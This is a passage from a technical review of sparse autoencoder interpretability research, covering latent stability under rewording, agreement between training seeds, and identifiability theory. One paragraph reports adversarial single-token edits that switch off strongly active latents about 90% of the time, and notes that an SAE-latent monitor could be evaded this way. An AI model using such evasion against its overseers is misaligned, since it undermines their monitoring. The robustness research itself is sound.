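The size of η is also informative. In the first four rows of the table, the gap shrinks by about 0.4 on average. Part of this shrinkage is a selection effect, because the test starts with latents that were active on the original text, and some of those had unusually high scores there by chance. But 44% of the lost latents had a gap of more than 0.55, over five times the average gap in the first row, so many losses involve a substantial fall in the score.

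### Interference and absorption

Interference can switch off a latent even when its feature is still present. In the example of three atoms at 120° to each other, it switched off the latent for the weaker of two features. An adjective might switch off a noun's latents in the same way.

Bolik and colleagues simulate this by adding a weighted sum of up to 2,000 randomly chosen atoms to the noun's activation. They scale the sum to the length of the activation itself. When all the weights are positive, the Gemma SAEs lose about as many latents in some layers as they do with real adjectives. Bolik and colleagues still think that interference is not the main cause, for two reasons:

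- In Gemma, the simulated losses occur mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grow with depth.
- GPT-2 small, Llama and Mistral respond to the simulation very differently from Gemma, but real adjectives cause similar losses in all of them.

This is good evidence against interference from random atoms. But a real adjective probably adds a few particular atoms, and the interference depends on how those atoms overlap with the noun's latents. We could test for interference more directly by running OMP or the lasso on the activation for "yellow shovel" with the SAE's own dictionary. Both methods account for what the other atoms explain, so they should usually recover a latent that interference has hidden. They should not normally recover one whose feature is gone, although they might select a near-duplicate atom in either case.

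The simulation also shows that random shifts are unlikely to explain the losses in Gemma. When the weights are a mixture of positive and negative, the Gemma SAEs lose few latents, even though the shift is as long as the activation. An adjective that removes half of the latents must therefore move the activation in a direction that the latents are sensitive to. In the other three models, mixed weights also remove many latents, so we can't rule out that their SAEs are sensitive to large shifts in any direction.

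*Absorption* occurs when a general latent stays off because a more specific one is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" latent that doesn't activate on algebra because an "algebra" latent does. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are. In the adjective study, a latent for old tools might replace the one for shovels.

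Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause either. The Gemma SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, yet they lose latents at about the same rate as the other SAEs. This evidence is indirect, because the SAEs without Matryoshka training were trained on different language models. Matryoshka training may also leave some absorption in place. A better test would be to check whether each lost latent is replaced by a newly active one that has a similar atom and is normally active on a narrower set of texts. If most were, absorption would be a good explanation.

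### Rewording without changing the meaning

Serbian offers an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert between them without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences to compare this change of script with other changes. The model is Gemma 3 27B, and its SAEs have 16,384 latents, of which about 10 to 20 are active on average. Karne compares the latents active on the last token and averages the IoU over all layers.

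| Sentences compared | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian translations, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If both versions have the same number of active latents, an IoU of 0.63 means about 23% of the original latents are no longer active. This is close to the 24% for Gemma 2 9B in Huang and colleagues' test, although the models, the sparsity and the token positions differ.

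By the same calculation, changing only the script removes about 16% of the latents. The words stay the same, so a change in meaning can't explain these losses. But the network receives different tokens and may well encode the script, so the losses may still reflect a real change in its activations.

These losses matter to anyone who relies on a latent's label. Karne finds that latents whose labels describe content fail to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. Tian and colleagues find similar failures within English. They show GPT-4.1-mini texts that activate a latent, ask it to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new texts activate the latent. Of the latents they tested in a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had a high interpretability score. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and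 23 on at most a fifth.

Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini don't seem to explain why some texts failed to activate a latent. In a blind test, human judges rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from texts that did activate the latent, compared with 83% for texts that had activated it. The true share of unreliable latents may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed a longer context, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled.

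Some changes in the code are too systematic to be random. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping them in a different format, or changing words or punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, across eight language models, added context and wrappers changed the latents more than changes to words or punctuation did. They also selected latents whose coefficients had repeatedly moved in the same direction and tested them on new variants of the same kind. These coefficients moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool of strongly responding latents.

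The added text must shift the activation systematically, because random jitter would not cause changes so consistently in one direction. However, the selected latents have the largest and most regular changes, so they aren't representative of all the latents that a rewording switches off.

### One synonym, or the worst possible token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, make the smallest changes, replacing a single token. The texts are harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art and science, with 200 pairs for each combination of dataset, model and SAE. They add "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the activation at the end.

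In one test, GPT-4.1-mini writes 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Li and colleagues then measure the share of the most active latents that remain among the most active after the change. The last column converts this share to an IoU.

| Model | Encoder | SAE latents | Top latents kept | Approximate IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 16,000 | 73.4% | 0.58 |
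| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 65,000 | 70.9% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 16,000 | 71.5% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 131,000 | 68.7% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,000 | 66.2% | 0.49 |

For both Gemma models, the wider SAE keeps slightly fewer latents, but the difference is under three percentage points and the test texts are not identical. Llama's lower figure could be due to the model or the encoder.

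These IoUs are lower than the 0.63 that Karne finds for whole paraphrases, even though a synonym is a smaller edit. Karne's SAEs have few active latents, and those may be further above their thresholds. The two studies also read the activation at different points. We therefore can't use these numbers to compare the effects of synonyms and paraphrases.

Li and colleagues also track five latents individually and find that replacing words with synonyms never switches any of them on or off. This need not contradict the 30% loss, because they chose the latents with the highest or lowest activation on the original text. The highest are usually far above their thresholds, where Huang and colleagues also find few losses. The lowest probably include many "dead" latents, which no text activates. We therefore can't infer from this result how stable the latents near the threshold are.

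In a second test, Li and colleagues search for the single-token change that disrupts the latents most. For Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, the worst changes leave only 20% to 30% of the top latents in place. A single token can also nearly double the overlap with the latents of an unrelated text. About 90% of attempts to switch off a particular strongly active latent succeed. A monitor based on one strong latent may therefore be reliable when people happen to use a synonym, but not when someone is trying to evade it.

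The replacement tokens often make no sense in context, such as a fragment of computer code in a film review. Because these tokens add something new to the text, it is reasonable for some new latents to activate, but losing most of the old ones is harder to justify.

### Did the model change, or only its code?

Li and colleagues argue that the language model itself barely changes. They train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the activation directly, to detect a broad property of the texts in each dataset, such as whether a request is harmful. The probes are at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share of cases they miss rises by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than two for most combinations of model and dataset.

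This shows that the activation still contains the topic, but not that it moved only slightly. A linear probe measures a single direction, so movement perpendicular to that direction doesn't change its score. For example, a probe that reads only the first of three coordinates gives the same score to (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), although these activations are 5.7 apart and each has length 5. The probe's label can also stay the same when its score changes. An SAE has thousands of encoder rows, so it will detect many shifts that one probe can't.

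We can't infer the size of the shift from the number of lost latents either, because a 30% loss could come from a large change in the model or a small one. By the estimate for Yeung's SAE on GPT-2 small, a random shift 10% as long as the activation replaces about two of 32 active latents. At that rate, replacing 30% of them would take a shift about half as long as the activation. But Duan's results for Gemma suggest that changes passing through the network may disrupt the code six to eleven times as much as random noise of the same size, in which case a shift of 5% to 8% would be enough.

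To find out why latents turn off when a text is reworded, researchers would have to measure the shift in activation, v = x′ − x, for each pair of texts. They could then move the original activation x the same distance in random directions and count how many latents turn off. If random shifts turned off as many latents as the rewording did, the SAE would be sensitive to any shift of that size, and the lost latents would be weak evidence about the model. If the rewording turned off many more, v would have to point against those latents' encoder rows, and the cosine between v and each row would measure how strongly. Running OMP on x′ would then help separate latents hidden by interference from those whose features are gone.

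Even a real change in the activation may not matter to the model's output. Mei and Ma show how to measure the effect on a classifier that reads the SAE's code. Because the classifier is linear, the change in its score is exactly the sum of each latent's change times its weight. In tests with two safety classifiers, up to 20 selected latents accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B.

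The rest of a language model is not linear, so the same test there requires an intervention. Researchers could add the lost atoms back to x′ with their original coefficients and run the rest of the network. If its predictions moved back towards those for the original text, the lost latents would correspond to something the network uses.

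## Do two training runs find the same features?

When two SAEs are trained on the same activations from the same network and differ only in their random seed, any difference between their dictionaries comes from training. Paulo and Belrose trained two such SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared, meaning that their encoder rows and atoms both matched at a cosine of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

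Most latents have either a close counterpart in the other run or none at all. Training more SAEs finds some of the missing counterparts, but each additional SAE finds only a few. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appear in none of the other eight, and this share seems to level off above zero as seeds are added.

Latents without a counterpart can still be easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scores 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it is active. The latent it is paired with in the other SAE responds to fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

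### Why the reported figures differ

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that high agreement between runs is achievable and that researchers should routinely report how much their runs agree. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which have 16,384 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, reach a PW-MCC of 0.80.

This number and the 42% measure different things. PW-MCC has no threshold for a match, so a pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.6 still counts as 0.6 in the average. Song and colleagues also report that 83% of the pairs have a cosine above 0.58. Combined with the average of 0.80, this means that between 48% and 83% of the pairs have a cosine of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule would give a lower figure, because it also requires the encoder rows to match.

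The rest of the gap could come from the SAEs themselves. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary gets wider. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, and they studied a different part of the network.

The two papers disagree about which encoder is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose find more shared latents in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the coefficients) than in TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK and BatchTopK score highest in Song and colleagues' comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues support Paulo and Belrose. They train many SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and estimate the probability that each latent reappears in another run, counting any atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. They call a latent "stable" if this probability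 is at least 95% and "unstable" if it is at most 5%.

| Encoder | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

One likely reason for the conflict is that PW-MCC averages over every latent, including those that are almost never active. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs have more of these rarely active latents, which match poorly between training runs.

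Song and colleagues also argue for TopK on theoretical grounds, using a theorem that two dictionaries must agree if both satisfy the spark condition and exactly reproduce a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² activations, where C(m, k) is the number of possible supports. In their synthetic test, with 16 atoms in 8 coordinates and k = 3, TopK recovers the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for the ReLU SAE. But even at this size the theorem requires 940,800 activations, and they used 50,000. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, it would require more than 10¹⁹⁴. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

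### Which latents come back

Latents that activate more often are more reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, the average cosine between matched atoms rises from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues find that unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable latents tend to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

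Unstable latents also matter less, on average, to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues switch off N randomly chosen stable latents, or 4N unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Switching off the unstable latents causes a much smaller loss of explained variance and a much smaller change in GPT-2's next-token predictions. A latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour could still be unstable, and this test would not reveal its importance because it measures average effects.

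The unstable latents still have some use, however. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the most reproducible latents of several runs. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

An atom's position within its dictionary predicts its stability better than its frequency does. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They measured *crowding*, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time and fires more often 61% of the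 time.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seems that every run should find an isolated direction. They found that crowded latents were not simply matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. The coefficients of matched latents have a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while those of the second-best match have a correlation of at most 0.03. Yeung also found that latents with a near neighbour are slightly more likely to reappear. These results don't contradict the coherence guarantees, which concern the atoms a method selects from a given dictionary, not the dictionary that training produces. An SAE could learn two similar atoms on every run and still switch between them when an activation moves slightly.

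In the same study, the share of latents that are stable falls as the number of active latents, k, increases, from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and about 3% at k = 256. Inactive latents explain part of the drop, but even among latents active often enough to analyse, about 16% are stable at k = 256. The lasso's recovery threshold for random dictionaries doesn't predict this pattern. With 8,192 atoms in Pythia-70M's 512 coordinates, it allows only 26 active atoms, so all three settings exceed it.

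### Longer training

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when the dictionary has settled. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their mean maximum cosine similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73. Random dictionaries of this size reach about 0.30 because the network has only 128 coordinates, so the same cosine is weaker evidence of similarity here than in a larger model.

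*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in language models. It compares SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 25 million tokens reconstructs almost as well as the reference. But only 29% of latents are strictly matched at 50 million tokens, up from 2% at 5 million.

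More data doesn't necessarily make the runs agree completely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it approaches the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. But they assume that training finds the minimum of the loss, and that all the minima share one dictionary apart from the order of the atoms. More data makes the average loss on the sample a better estimate of the true loss, but it can't make either assumption true. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

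### Different directions in the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues find evidence that when a latent fails to reappear in a second SAE, the second SAE covers the same part of activation space with different atoms rather than missing it altogether. The unstable atoms of one SAE occupy a smaller subspace than the stable ones, with an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the number of coordinates, compared with 80–81% for the stable atoms. The main directions of this subspace also fit the unstable atoms of other runs well. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable atoms by their direction works almost as well on another SAE.

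Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen using 32-dimensional synthetic data, generated from 80 atoms in general directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recover the 80 almost perfectly. They also partly recover the plane, but the latents for its 20 atoms reappear only about a quarter of the time, because the data determine the plane without determining which directions within it to use.

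The subspace in GPT-2 is a much weaker constraint than a plane. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length, so we should compare the overlap between runs with this baseline rather than with zero. The subspace also has room for hundreds of atoms that are far apart, which is why Lim and colleagues can find that isolated atoms are the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

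Runs can also differ because some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues find that in Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each of several such concepts, including years, colours, temperatures and days of the week, lie on a smooth curve or surface. An SAE could *capture* this shape with a small, fixed group of atoms whose coefficients vary along it. For a circle, two atoms that span its plane would be enough if negative coefficients were allowed. The SAE could instead *tile* the shape, with different atoms active on different parts.

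All five SAE types they test spread each of these shapes over many partly redundant atoms instead of capturing it compactly, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*. When the concept is the year, for example, some latents respond to the last digit, so they are active once every ten years, while others respond to the decade. There are many equally good ways to divide a continuous concept among several atoms, so Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect different seeds to produce different divisions.

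This is a plausible prediction, but their main experiments compare types of SAE, not seeds. The usual matching rules could also miss the effect. Suppose two runs each place 12 evenly spaced atoms around a circle, with the second set rotated by 15° (half a step). Every atom has a counterpart in the other run with a cosine of 0.97, so all 12 latents would count as shared, even though each one covers parts of two latents in the other run. Only shapes with sparser tilings, or shapes that bend through many dimensions, would produce the low cosines that Paulo and Belrose report.

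### The same dictionary with different codes

Suppose that every run did learn the same dictionary. The codes could still differ, as Nelson and colleagues prove with a specially constructed dictionary. Its first k atoms are perpendicular. Two more atoms lie in the plane of the last two of these, tilted towards each other, and all remaining atoms lie in the space that the first k span. For k = 2, the four main atoms could be

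(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (3, 3) is then 3 times the sum of the first two atoms, or about 2.24 times the sum of the last two. The same exchange works for every vector this dictionary can reconstruct. So for any continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms, there is a second continuous encoder that gives exactly the same reconstructions but uses a different set of atoms on some inputs.

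As stated, the theorem doesn't cover TopK, because it requires a continuous encoder and a TopK code jumps when one latent replaces another. The proof uses continuity only to show that the second encoder is also continuous. Without the continuity requirement, the construction also works for TopK, but the second encoder may be one that no TopK SAE could implement.

The dictionary is also extreme in that all its atoms lie in k dimensions, which would be 40 out of 768 for the SAEs on Pythia-160M. The theorem proves that agreement between dictionaries doesn't guarantee agreement between codes, but it gives no reason to think trained dictionaries are like this one.

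### When both must agree

To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues relax the classical restricted isometry condition, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. Their *approximate restricted isometry* covers only the groups of atoms that occur in the data. Let S be the union of the supports of two independent activations. The dictionary D satisfies the condition at level δ if, for almost every such pair, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z that uses only atoms in S.

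Their main theorem is about two SAEs trained on the same data. It assumes that, for both of them:

- the dictionary satisfies approximate restricted isometry at some level δ < 1;
- for every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common;
- on each observed support, the coefficients fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions;
- no activation is longer than B;
- every reconstruction error has length at most ε, where ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

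Here α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) is a lower bound on how much different supports differ in direction. The constant ζ, which measures how varied the coefficients are, is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a matrix of k codes that share a support in each SAE.

Under these assumptions, we can reorder the second SAE's atoms and flip some of their signs so that each differs from its counterpart by at most 2ρ, and the two codes for any activation differ by at most

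2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ), where ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)).

Both limits shrink to zero as ε does. The proof treats each support as a flat k-dimensional patch. If both SAEs reconstruct the data well, every patch of the first must lie close to a patch of the second. When two patches of the first SAE share exactly one atom, the matching patches of the second do too, so the atoms can be paired one by one.

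After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean and found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The version above includes the correction. Lean verifies the pairing of atoms and both bounds, but the step that derives ζ from the corrected assumption has only a written proof. The formal proof also shows that two other assumptions in the paper are unnecessary.

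The theorem is far from applying to a trained SAE. For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the average squared distance of the Gram eigenvalues from 1 is 0.183, so δ must be at least √0.183, or 0.43. With activations of length 1 and k = 40, ζ can't be more than about 1.3. The largest error the theorem allows is then about 0.004, while the SAE's typical error is 0.41. The ζ that the proof guarantees is much smaller than 1.3, because it shrinks as the number of possible supports grows.

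### What the identifiable SAEs achieve

Nelson and colleagues use the theory to modify a TopK SAE in three steps. They first allow negative coefficients by selecting the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values. They then add a penalty that pushes atoms that score highly on the same activation towards being perpendicular. Finally, they replace the one-step encoder with a *multistep encoder*, which computes a code, uses it to correct the pre-activations, selects again, and does this five times. The corrections let active atoms cancel the interference they cause.

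The table compares pairs of SAEs trained with different seeds. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column shows results with OMP in place of the encoder, using each SAE's own dictionary.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Atom cosine | IoU, encoder | IoU, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | + negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
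| Synthetic | + isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | + multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | + negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | + isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | + multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

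On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the runs agree almost perfectly. Part of the improvement over TopK comes from the design of the test. About half of the true coefficients are negative, so an SAE with only non-negative coefficients would need two latents for each true atom, but it has only one.

On Pythia-160M, allowing negative coefficients alone gives the highest overlap between runs. Its IoU of 0.631 means that two runs share about 31 of 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK. Adding the isometry penalty reduces this to about 28, and adding the multistep encoder reduces it to 22, slightly below the TopK SAE that the changes were meant to improve. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty raises the IoU from 0.524 to 0.585, but the multistep encoder again gives the lowest IoU, 0.356.

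OMP also behaves differently on real activations, where its codes agree across runs less often than the encoder's do, for all four SAEs and in both models. As the four-atom dictionary showed, an encoder can be more stable than the best sparse code without being more accurate. The isometry penalty raises OMP's agreement on Pythia-160M from 0.398 to 0.472, even though the atoms themselves agree slightly less. This is the paper's best evidence that overlap between atoms affects sparse codes of real activations.

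Nelson and colleagues also ran tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs, on the Pythia-160M versions:

| SAE | Model's loss with reconstructed activations (lower is better) | Concept detection from latents | Removing a spurious correlation | Targeted removal of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| + negative coefficients | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
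| + isometry penalty | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| + multistep encoder | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The most reproducible SAE has the worst score in three of the four columns, although the differences in concept detection are tiny. Someone who chose an SAE by these scores would not choose the one whose codes are most likely to stay the same after retraining. The test for spurious correlations may favour TopK because the test switches latents off by setting them to zero, and zero is a less natural "off" state when coefficients can be negative.

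### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

In the synthetic data, the encoder's agreement is 0.487. OMP reaches 0.914 on the same learned dictionary when negative coefficients are allowed. Nelson and colleagues therefore identify the encoder as the bottleneck. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the dictionary, because better inference on the SAE's atoms barely helped in their synthetic tests.

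The two results come from dictionaries of different quality. Nelson and colleagues trained on about 80 million synthetic activations. When they allowed negative coefficients, the atoms of two runs had an average cosine of 0.935. With atoms that good, most of the remaining disagreement comes from the encoder. Their plain TopK SAE has an atom cosine of only 0.606, and OMP raises its IoU only from 0.113 to 0.172, the same pattern Barin-Pacela and colleagues found. Both results fit Choi and colleagues' experiments, where better inference helped only when the dictionary was nearly right.

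Training with a poor encoder can also produce a poor dictionary. On synthetic data, replacing the one-step encoder with the multistep one raises the atom cosine from 0.933 to 0.999.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the results on Pythia-160M. OMP doesn't improve agreement there, and the multistep encoder lowers reconstruction error but makes both atoms and codes less reproducible. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though they also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few. A more flexible encoder may also find more ways to use accidental overlaps between atoms, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's matching-pursuit SAEs did. To test whether training gets stuck, researchers could start several runs from slightly different random perturbations of the same dictionary and see whether they diverge.

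### What agreement reveals about the network

A latent that reappears with many seeds is unlikely to be an accident of its starting weights. Stability across seeds can therefore provide information that interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic explanations still scored well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

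Runs can also agree because they share parts of their training setup. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities between SAEs for neighbouring layers may partly reflect that choice. In Liu's experiments, restarting inactive latents during training raises the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later falls below the level reached without restarts. Most comparisons in this section also use the same data in the same order for every seed, which probably increases the agreement between runs.

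Every run also minimises the same loss, so all of them can make the same mistake. Suppose a network uses two perpendicular features, d₁ and d₂, which always occur together with equal strength. A single atom halfway between them reconstructs the data perfectly with one active latent instead of two. The training objective favours this atom, so every SAE would learn the same direction, even though it is neither d₁ nor d₂.

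Two runs can disagree even when both recover the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 true atoms. The best latent for each atom had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77 because it also counts the surplus latents, which each run uses differently.

Two latents with closely matching atoms may still do different things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical atoms and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular atoms and always be active together, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. The first case arises when one SAE uses a direction for some inputs and another SAE uses it for others. Latents can also be compared by their effect on the model's output, which neither the atoms nor the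 coefficients determine alone. Suvorikova and colleagues also find that the weakest latents, which carry about 10% of the total squared coefficients, account for 28–40% of the difference in coefficients between runs. Low overall agreement may therefore come largely from latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

Researchers have to intervene on a latent's direction to find out whether the network uses it. Yeung did this by removing matched latents from GPT-2 small and comparing the effects. A match in such a test shows that two latents have the same effect, but not that the effect comes from a single feature. In the example of d₁ and d₂, removing the merged latent would change the output in the same way in every run. To separate the two features, researchers would need inputs on which only one of them is active.

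## Do width, encoder and threshold choices trade interpretability against stability?

Training an SAE requires choosing how wide to make the dictionary, how to compute and penalise the codes, and how many latents the threshold should let through. A design might make codes more stable by learning cruder latents that are harder to interpret, or it might improve both stability and interpretability. Most studies of SAE designs can't distinguish these outcomes because, besides reconstruction, they measure only stability or only interpretability.

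### Wider dictionaries

In theory, width should have little effect on the stability of a fixed encoder. If k stays the same, noise flips only slightly more latents in a much wider dictionary. This fits the synonym test on Gemma, where the share of top latents lost was less than three percentage points higher for the wider SAEs.

Width matters more for retraining, where agreement between seeds falls as the dictionary grows. Song and colleagues use synthetic data to show that this effect depends on the number of true features, and that having too few latents reduces agreement as well as having too many. With 80 latents for 800 true atoms in 20 coordinates, the average cosine is 0.74 between latents and their matching true atoms, and 0.62 between runs. These figures are not far above chance, since random atoms would score about 0.67 and 0.50 in so few coordinates.

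An SAE also gives more latents to common features than to rare ones. Song and colleagues sort the 800 atoms into ten equal groups, with the most common group occurring ten times as often as the rarest. A group's number of latents grows roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, which would give the most common group about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest fewer than two. A single SAE can therefore be too narrow for rare features and, if it is large enough, too wide for common ones. With 400,000 true atoms, an SAE of width 80 learns reproducible latents mostly for the most common features, while one of width 10,000 also learns them for much rarer ones. So widening a dictionary might add reproducible latents even while the average agreement falls.

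Atoms that reappear after retraining tend to keep their labels. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain matched latents from two TopK SAEs and rate how similar the two explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7, based on 20 pairs per group. These ratings don't show whether the labels are correct.

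### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary gets wider, several specific latents often replace a general one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, separate latents for algebra and geometry might replace one for mathematics. Splitting can make the description more detailed, but it can also lead to absorption, as when the "math" latent stays off on algebra.

Suppose a network represents mathematics with a direction g and algebra with a perpendicular direction h, both of length 1. A text about algebra gives x = g + h, and any other mathematical text gives x = g. Two SAEs can both reconstruct these activations exactly:

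- A *clean* SAE has atoms g and h, and its encoder rows equal its atoms. Both latents are active on algebra.
- An *absorbing* SAE has atoms g and (g + h)/√2. The encoder row of its general latent is g − h, which scores 1 on other mathematics but 0 on algebra. Only the specific latent, with encoder row √2·h, is active on algebra.

The absorbing SAE has a lower sparsity penalty, because its coefficients for algebra add up to 1.41 instead of 2. But its supports are less stable. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 on every latent, the clean SAE has a margin of 0.5 on both kinds of text. The absorbing SAE has longer encoder rows, so the same shift moves its scores further and its margin is 0.35.

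If one training run produced the clean SAE and another the absorbing one, both pairs of latents would have cosines of at least 0.707 between their encoder rows and between their atoms. Paulo and Belrose's rule, the usual one for matching latents, would therefore count both latents as shared, although the two codes for an algebra text have an IoU of only 0.5.

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by training a small inner part of the dictionary to reconstruct x on its own. If that part contains only the general latent, switching the latent off on algebra doubles the squared error from 1 to 2, so training favors keeping it on.

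This benefit may come with lower retraining stability. Song and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK selection reach a PW-MCC of 0.63 on Pythia-160M and 0.58 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. They tuned each type for reproducibility, so the gap isn't simply due to a poor choice of sparsity. However, they didn't measure absorption in these SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs in the adjective study showed no sign of better support stability either, losing about as many latents as the others.

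### Restricting where the atoms can point

An *archetypal SAE* requires every atom to be a weighted average of training activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The atoms therefore lie in the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest convex region containing all the activations. An ordinary SAE can learn directions that resemble no activation, and these can differ between seeds. The constraint removes some of this freedom, so it should make the atoms more consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues list archetypal SAEs among the proposed remedies for inconsistent latents, but warn that they may lose some representational power.

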